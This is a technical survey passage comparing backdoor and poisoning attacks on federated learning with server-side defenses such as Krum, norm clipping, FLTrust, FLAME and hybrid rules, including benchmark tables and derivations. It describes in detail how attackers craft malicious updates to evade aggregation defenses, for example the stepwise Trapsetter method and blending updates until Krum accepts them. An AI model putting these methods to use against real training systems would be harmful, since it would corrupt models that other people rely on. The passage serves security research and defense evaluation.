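1. Four numbers control the poisoned training: the share of poisoned data, the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate.
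2. The other two adjust the result. In each layer, the attacker picks the fraction $\alpha$ of entries where the poisoned update $u$ differs most from a clean one, $u^c$, and replaces each with $u_j-\beta(u_j-u^c_j)$.

With $\beta=0.5$, for instance, an entry of 0.8 whose clean value is 0.2 becomes 0.5. Against Krum, training the two stages in turn gave nearly 100% backdoor accuracy, while training them together for the same number of steps gave about 80%.

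Five of 100 clients were malicious and the server sampled ten per round, so about 42% of rounds contained an attacker. The data was IID and the trigger was a stamped pattern. Under Krum and the median, the learned attack reached about 100% backdoor accuracy within 100 rounds. Under norm clipping it took 220 rounds, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack without its scaling step never passed 50%. The clipping limit is 0.05 in the paper's main text and 0.02 in its appendix. The comparison attack is weak because, without scaling, it may not use all of the allowed norm. A stamped pattern also gets past clipping without any learning.

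The results against defenses that repair the finished model are more informative. The server averaged updates normally, then pruned suspicious neurons or clipped their activations. Both repairs greatly reduced the simpler backdoor, but the learned one survived because the simulator included the repair when it computed the reward. Fenaux and colleagues' combination of Krum and fine-tuning relies on the same two-stage idea, so there is reason to expect that an attacker could train against it too. The learned backdoor also lasted longer. Under plain averaging, 200 rounds after the attack stopped, its accuracy was still 80%, while Neurotoxin, Anticipate and the simpler backdoor were all below 40%.

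The attack depends heavily on correctly guessing the server's rule. It failed when the server clipped updates but the attacker had trained its policy for plain averaging. The policy had probably learned to build a backdoor far from the global model, and clipping allowed only a short step toward it. The paper's explanation is that the server could easily filter out such aggressive updates, but clipping shortens updates and doesn't reject them. Li, Wu and colleagues leave attacks without knowledge of the rule as an open problem. One possible approach is meta-learning, which trains a policy to adapt quickly to new situations. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have since used it to build an attack in *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning*.

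Another successor, *POLAR* (2025), changes what the policy controls by training it to choose which layers to poison. Zhuang and colleagues had found the layers that carry a backdoor by swapping them one at a time. *POLAR* claims that its attack stays effective across network types and defenses.

### A defense trained against learned attackers

A server can practice in a simulator too. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, model the contest as a game in which the server commits to a defense policy and the attacker responds as well as it can. The server's policy also sets three numbers per round: a norm limit, the share of extreme values to trim from each parameter, and the strength of a final repair step like those above. Training has two stages:

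1. Before federated learning starts, the server simulates ten clients, using artificial images that it generates from a small root dataset. It samples attack types, lets simulated attackers improve against its policy, and improves the policy in turn.
2. During the first 50 rounds on MNIST, or 100 on CIFAR-10, it continues to adjust the policy to the attack it is actually facing.

Both stages were necessary. Under a fixed untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 13% with the first stage alone and 38% with the second alone. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 71%.

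The table shows backdoor accuracy on MNIST after 250 rounds, with 5% of all clients malicious (20% for the distributed backdoor).

| Backdoor accuracy (%) | Krum | Clipping with noise | Learned defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled backdoor | 82.6 | 42.5 | 0.9 |
| Distributed backdoor | 43.9 | 21.5 | 22.6 |
| Learned backdoor | 99.0 | 89.9 | 21.0 |

The adaptive defense has a large advantage over fixed rules against the learned backdoor, but the test favored the defender because the attacker trained before the first round, against the server's initial policy, while the server kept adapting. An attacker that kept training might catch up, although it would have to infer the server's changing settings from the global models.

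Another variant of the defense held the unscaled backdoor to 1.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. Under FLTrust, the same backdoor reached 100% accuracy with only 5% of clients malicious. But the variant's server had trained against the same fixed attacks used in the test, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would handle unfamiliar ones.

In the CIFAR-10 test where the server didn't know the trigger, backdoor accuracy still reached nearly 50% by the end of training. The defense eliminated the backdoor only when the server knew the trigger and the target class and had trained its policy on the clients' real data. Reconstructing likely triggers and client data during training helped considerably. The paper blurs the reconstructed images to protect privacy, but rebuilding clients' data from their updates still undercuts the main reason for using federated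 learning.

The convergence theorem doesn't cover backdoor attacks either, because it assumes that whatever helps the attacker hurts the server in proportion. That is true of untargeted attacks, but a backdoor attacker also wants the model to work well on ordinary inputs. The defense also depends on root data, as FLTrust does. Under a fixed untargeted attack on MNIST, cutting the root dataset from 100 examples to 20 lowered main-task accuracy from 89.5% to 69.0%, because the smaller set contained no examples of two of the ten digits.

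## What the constraints cost the attacker, defense by defense

Every adaptive attack exploits whatever the server's rule doesn't restrict. The table gives one strong attack on each defense, taken where possible from tests that ran the defense roughly as published. For backdoors, the result column gives backdoor accuracy under plain averaging, then under the defense. For attacks on accuracy, it gives the defended model's main-task accuracy without an attack, then with one. The malicious share of clients in each round is the same as in the whole population, except in the first row, where one attacker joined 29 honest clients in every round.

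| Defense and attacker's goal | What the constraint leaves free | Attack | Malicious share | Result (%) | What the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping, backdoor on common inputs | Direction | Projected training, Anticipate or Neurotoxin | 3.3% | over 95 → under 10 | The limit |
| Norm clipping, stamped-pattern backdoor | Direction, with no honest resistance | Backdoor scaled to the limit | 5% | 99.6 → 90.5 | The limit |
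| Norm clipping, accuracy | Direction | Reversed signs at full length | 10% | 66 → 14 | The limit, own clean data |
| FLTrust, backdoor | Sideways direction | Poisoned critical layers | 10% | 93.8 → 86.0 | Own clean data |
| FLTrust, accuracy | Sideways direction, a few coordinates | Poison pill | 20% | 52 → 11 | Own clients' data |
| FLAME, backdoor | A few layers, a push shared by all attackers | Poisoned critical layers | 10% | 95.4 → 89.4 | Own clean data |
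| FLAME, accuracy | A few coordinates | Poison pill | 20% | 51 → 13 | Own clients' data |
| MESAS, backdoor | Possibly the signs of tiny changes | Distance matched to clean models | 45% | 83.7 → 1.9 | The metrics, own clean data |
| Krum, then fine-tuning, backdoor | The strongest backdoor Krum accepts | Blend with the honest average | 40% | 100 → 36.3 | The rule, all honest updates |
| DnC, accuracy | A small shared shift | Honest average plus a harmful direction | 20% | 67.6 → 61.5 | The rule, all honest updates |
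| Chunked spectral filter, accuracy | A small shift in every chunk | HIDRA | 20% | 94 → 7 | The rule, all honest updates |
| RandEigen, accuracy | Updates near the honest average | HIDRA, not adapted to RandEigen | 20% | 81.1 → 76.8 | The older filters' rule, all honest updates |

The rows come from different datasets and networks, so small differences between them mean little. The good results for DnC also came from IID data, and on FEMNIST the adaptive attack reduced its accuracy by 78.6 points.

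Only four of the twelve attackers saw the honest updates. The attacker in the FLTrust paper knew everything, including the server update, and lowered the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two points. The pill attack lowered it by 41 points, also on CIFAR-10 but with a weaker network, and its attacker needed only its own clients' data. The quality of the attacker's search seems to matter more than the amount of information it has, at least at the shares of malicious clients in the table.

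### Why a backdoor needs less room

An update that immediately harms ordinary accuracy has to point against the honest updates, which a trust score can detect. An update perpendicular to the honest ones does little harm in a single step unless the server's reference is poor, so the attacker has to repeat it over many rounds.

Repeated pushes of size $b$ (at most $fM/n$ under clipping) move the model no farther than $b/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the share of the drift that honest clients undo each round. Near a well-trained model, the ordinary loss grows with the square of the distance. With curvature $h$, the lasting damage is about

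$$\tfrac12\,h\,\Big(\frac{b}{\kappa}\Big)^2 .$$

Ten times as many malicious clients then do a hundred times the damage. This may partly explain why Shejwalkar and colleagues saw clipping lose less than a point of accuracy at 1% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, while Yang and colleagues saw it lose almost all its accuracy at 10%.

A backdoor on rare inputs avoids both limits. The model has never learned the attacker's answer, so the loss on those inputs starts high and falls steeply, and honest data hardly pulls the model back. Suppose $b=0.02$, $h=1$ and $\kappa=5\%$. An attacker who targets accuracy can move the model at most 0.4, which raises the ordinary loss by 0.08. If the backdoor loss falls by 10 per unit of distance, a backdoor attacker with the same budget lowers it by 2 in ten rounds. Backdoors on common inputs lie between these two cases.

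### Covert poisoning as an optimization problem

Wei, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning*, write the trade between disguise and damage as one problem. The attacker picks a target model $w^*$ and looks for submissions that minimize

$$\|\hat w - w^*\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat w = \mathcal{A}(\text{malicious models},\ \text{honest models}),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation rule and $\hat w$ its output. Any remaining distance to $w^*$ is the price of the defense.

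Plain averaging charges almost nothing. Let $P$ be the malicious clients' share of the total weight, $\bar w_a$ the average of their own clean models and $\bar w_h$ the honest average. An attacker who uses its own models as an estimate of the honest ones sends

$$\frac{w^*-(1-P)\,\bar w_a}{P},$$

and the server misses the target by $(1-P)\,\|\bar w_h-\bar w_a\|$. (The theorem in the paper has a different sign and coefficient, which do not follow from the preceding line of its proof.) In the opening example of four clients, $P$ is 0.25, the target is $(0,3)$ and the honest average is $(2.3,1.3)$. If the attacker's own clean model is $(2.5,1.3)$, it sends $(-7.5,8.1)$ and the server lands on $(-0.15,3)$. The attacker's error is three quarters of the gap between its own clean model and the honest average.

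Krum restricts the attacker more. Wei and colleagues craft one malicious model and have the other malicious clients submit models very close to it, which improves its score. With 50 clients, ten of them malicious, Krum adds up each model's distances to its 38 nearest neighbors. Nine of the crafted model's neighbors are malicious, so it has to be close to only 29 honest ones. The attacker takes gradient steps toward its goal, simulates Krum after each one, and shortens the step whenever Krum would pick another model.

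A simple model shows how much room this leaves. Suppose honest models lie at a distance $s$ from their average, in unrelated directions, and the crafted model lies at a distance $D$ in yet another direction. With $U$ clients and $M$ malicious ones, it wins if

$$D \le s\,\sqrt{2\Big(\frac{U-M-2}{U-2M-1}\Big)^2-1}\, .$$

For 50 clients, the limit is $s$ with one malicious client, $1.26s$ with six and $1.56s$ with ten. With squared distances, which Krum originally used, the limit for ten malicious clients falls to $1.27s$. In both cases, the limit is proportional to how much the honest clients' updates differ.

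In the main tests, the attacker wanted a digit classifier to give every digit the label of the digit before it (with 0 labeled as 9). After 50 rounds under Krum, an attacker who saw all the honest models got the label it wanted 90.4% of the time, compared with 54.6% for one who saw only its own clients' models.

In these tests, the version of the attack that Krum selected more often did less damage. After 70 rounds, Krum had selected the version that needs less computation every time, but the global model gave the attacker's answer only 3.2% of the time. Krum selected the full version, without access to honest models, only 6.4% of the time, yet the global model gave the attacker's answer 70% of the time. The first result is what we would expect if disguising the malicious update left no room for the attack. The second is hard to explain, because every honest client holds data that contradicts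 the attack and Krum would have chosen an honest model in most rounds.

Wei and colleagues also built a blind version for an attacker who doesn't know the rule. It compares each new global model with its last submission, then strengthens the attack if the two are close and weakens it if they are not. Under Krum, it reached 75.7% with 20% of the clients malicious, 40.4% with 16% and 11.6% with 12%. The room in the formula above shrinks only from $1.56s$ to $1.26s$ over that range, so the sharp drop probably also comes from honest clients undoing the attack whenever Krum picks one of them.

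The paper covers only plain averaging, Krum and trimmed mean, so its formal approach still needs to be tested against clipping, FLTrust and FLAME. Its targeted attack is also easier to notice than a covert backdoor, because relabeling every digit ruins ordinary accuracy.

### The spread of honest updates

*Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024) links the attacker's room to deviate to the spread of honest updates, as Karimireddy and colleagues' bound does, and recommends momentum as a remedy. If the running average gives weight $\beta$ to its previous value, the standard deviation of independent noise is multiplied by $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$, which reduces it to 23% at $\beta=0.9$. Momentum cannot remove differences that come from the clients' data, because these stay the same from round to round.

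Their own attack fits this division. Without knowing the rule, it changes the parameters the network is most sensitive to and slowly poisons the others. Even with momentum, it lowered accuracy by up to 55% on IID data, and it could make training diverge on non-IID data.

The results of Wei and colleagues are consistent with this. Against trimmed mean, the blind attack succeeded 34.6% of the time on IID data, 64.8% on moderately uneven data and 70.2% on the most uneven data. In a separate task (telling odd digits from even ones under Krum), attackers who knew only their own clients' models raised the error to 22.2% on IID data and 33.3% on the most uneven data. Uneven data makes honest models harder to estimate, and Krum selected the malicious model in 80% of rounds instead of 92%. The extra room that uneven data gives the attacker apparently outweighed the poorer estimate. Part of the increase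 came from the task itself, since the error under harmless random noise also rose, from 15.5% to 18.9%.

### Requiring an attack to pass several rules

An early version of *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring the attacker's capability by client heterogeneity, but a later version drops the measure. The paper's main contribution is a server that runs several aggregation rules in each round. If the server has a small clean dataset, it keeps the result with the lowest loss on that data (Hybrid-R). Without one, it treats the rules' outputs as a new set of updates and filters them with another rule, which clusters updates by their low-frequency components (Hybrid-NR). An attacker has to find an update that does harm under all the rules at once.

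In the tests, 30 clients with non-IID data trained for 100 rounds on phone-sensor data, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Averaged over the attacks, both versions lost well under 10 points of accuracy, even with 30% to 50% of clients malicious. None of the single rules did well everywhere. Centered clipping around the previous aggregate failed completely on all three tasks against an attack that estimates the server's reference and adds a perpendicular perturbation. Yang and colleagues had not attacked this published form of centered clipping.

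Trapsetter is their attack on the hybrid servers:

1. A malicious client trains honestly and uses the result as an estimate of the next global model.
2. It searches a grid of nearby models, varying two directions: the line of its own clean update and a random direction. It picks the one with the lowest accuracy on its validation data, which is the trap.
3. It sends an update that cancels the expected honest updates and moves a plain average toward the trap. A random factor sets how far along that line the average goes, and at a factor of 1 it lands exactly on the trap.

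When the factor is 1, step 3 matches the averaging formula above, with the trap as the target $w^*$. Under Hybrid-R, Trapsetter lowered accuracy by 5 to 15 points more than other attacks when 30% to 50% of clients were malicious. Yue and colleagues call Trapsetter a dedicated attack on hybrid defenses, and they expect simpler attacks to do better against Krum and trimmed mean.

The attack adapts only loosely to the hybrid server. The attacker never simulates the set of rules, and a random direction in a large network does little harm, so the search effectively moves along one line. An attacker who simulated the rules could choose the update that does the most harm under whichever rule limits it most. Hybrid-R also cannot detect a backdoor that leaves the loss on clean data unchanged.

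Yue and colleagues found that resistance to untargeted attacks doesn't carry over to backdoor attacks. DnC held up fairly well on Fashion-MNIST against three untargeted attacks with fewer than half the clients malicious, but not against the backdoor attacks Neurotoxin and 3DFed. However, they define an attack's impact as the change in test accuracy, and it is unclear what that measures for a backdoor.

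### The same backdoors under one protocol

Different papers give their attackers different shares of clients, schedules and amounts of data, which makes their claims hard to compare. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides a common framework with 14 attacks and 17 defenses, and compares a representative selection of them. Its CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 clients, with ten of them sampled per round and the data split using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The attacker controlled 10% of all clients, did not know the server's rule, and took part only when the server selected one of its clients, so about a third of rounds had no attacker. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds. The reported figures are averages over the last 30 rounds.

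| Backdoor accuracy (%) | Stamped pattern | Pattern split among attackers | Rare inputs | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 3.4 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 100.0 |

Like FTA, A3FL and IBA use the global model to design the trigger. IBA's trigger worked up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had sent a poisoned update. Limiting the size of updates cannot stop an attack that needs so little change to the model.

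The clipping results agree with the earlier papers. Clipping reduced the success of a single scaled-up attack from 99.4% to 0%, as its designers intended. It had no effect on backdoors on rare inputs, as Wang and colleagues had found. It gave a nine-point benefit against a stamped pattern, about the same as in Fenaux and colleagues' test with one malicious client among 20. On FEMNIST it had no benefit (66.9% with clipping, 65.2% with plain averaging).

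Dao and colleagues measured a backdoor accuracy of 58.0% on rare inputs under FLAME, contradicting the 4.0% reported in the original paper. Under the simple stamped pattern, FLAME did worse than no defense. In rounds with an attacker, it caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it dropped were malicious. These rates imply that it dropped about four of the ten clients, the most its majority rule allows. Dropping four at random would have caught about 40% of the malicious updates.

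Zhuang and colleagues had found that FLAME stopped a plain stamped pattern on the same type of network, with a backdoor accuracy of 3.3%. They used IID data, and their attacker did not wait for the model to converge. Late in training, honest updates on non-IID data have little in common, so a malicious update with a consistent signal may sit closer to the center of the cluster than honest ones. The server's learning rate may also account for some of the gap to plain averaging. Dao and colleagues fixed it at 0.1 for the defenses that use one, and found that a rate this low makes a backdoor slower to plant. They also concede that FLAME's clustering is sensitive to its settings.

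Krum held the stamped pattern to 5.1% here, but Fenaux and colleagues reached 96.9% with half the malicious share, using an adaptive attack that blended each malicious update with the honest average until Krum accepted it. Their attacker also saw all the honest updates and took part in every round, so blending alone doesn't explain the difference. The figures in the table above are therefore closer to a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve. They do not cover FLTrust, because the protocol gives the server no clean data.

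The distributed backdoor splits its pattern among attackers. The paper that introduced it reported that it beats a single shared pattern, but Dao and colleagues found the reverse when the server picks clients at random. In the original experiments all attackers took part at the same time, and under that schedule the split pattern also did better in BackFed. Yang and colleagues used the distributed backdoor as their baseline against FLAME, so its low scores there may partly reflect a weak attack.

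Neurotoxin's advantage depended on the malicious clients sharing one dataset. With separate data, each client computes its own set of coordinates to avoid, and their updates no longer point in the same direction. Dao and colleagues add that the original Neurotoxin experiments trained and tested the backdoor on the same data, which would make the attack look more effective than it is.
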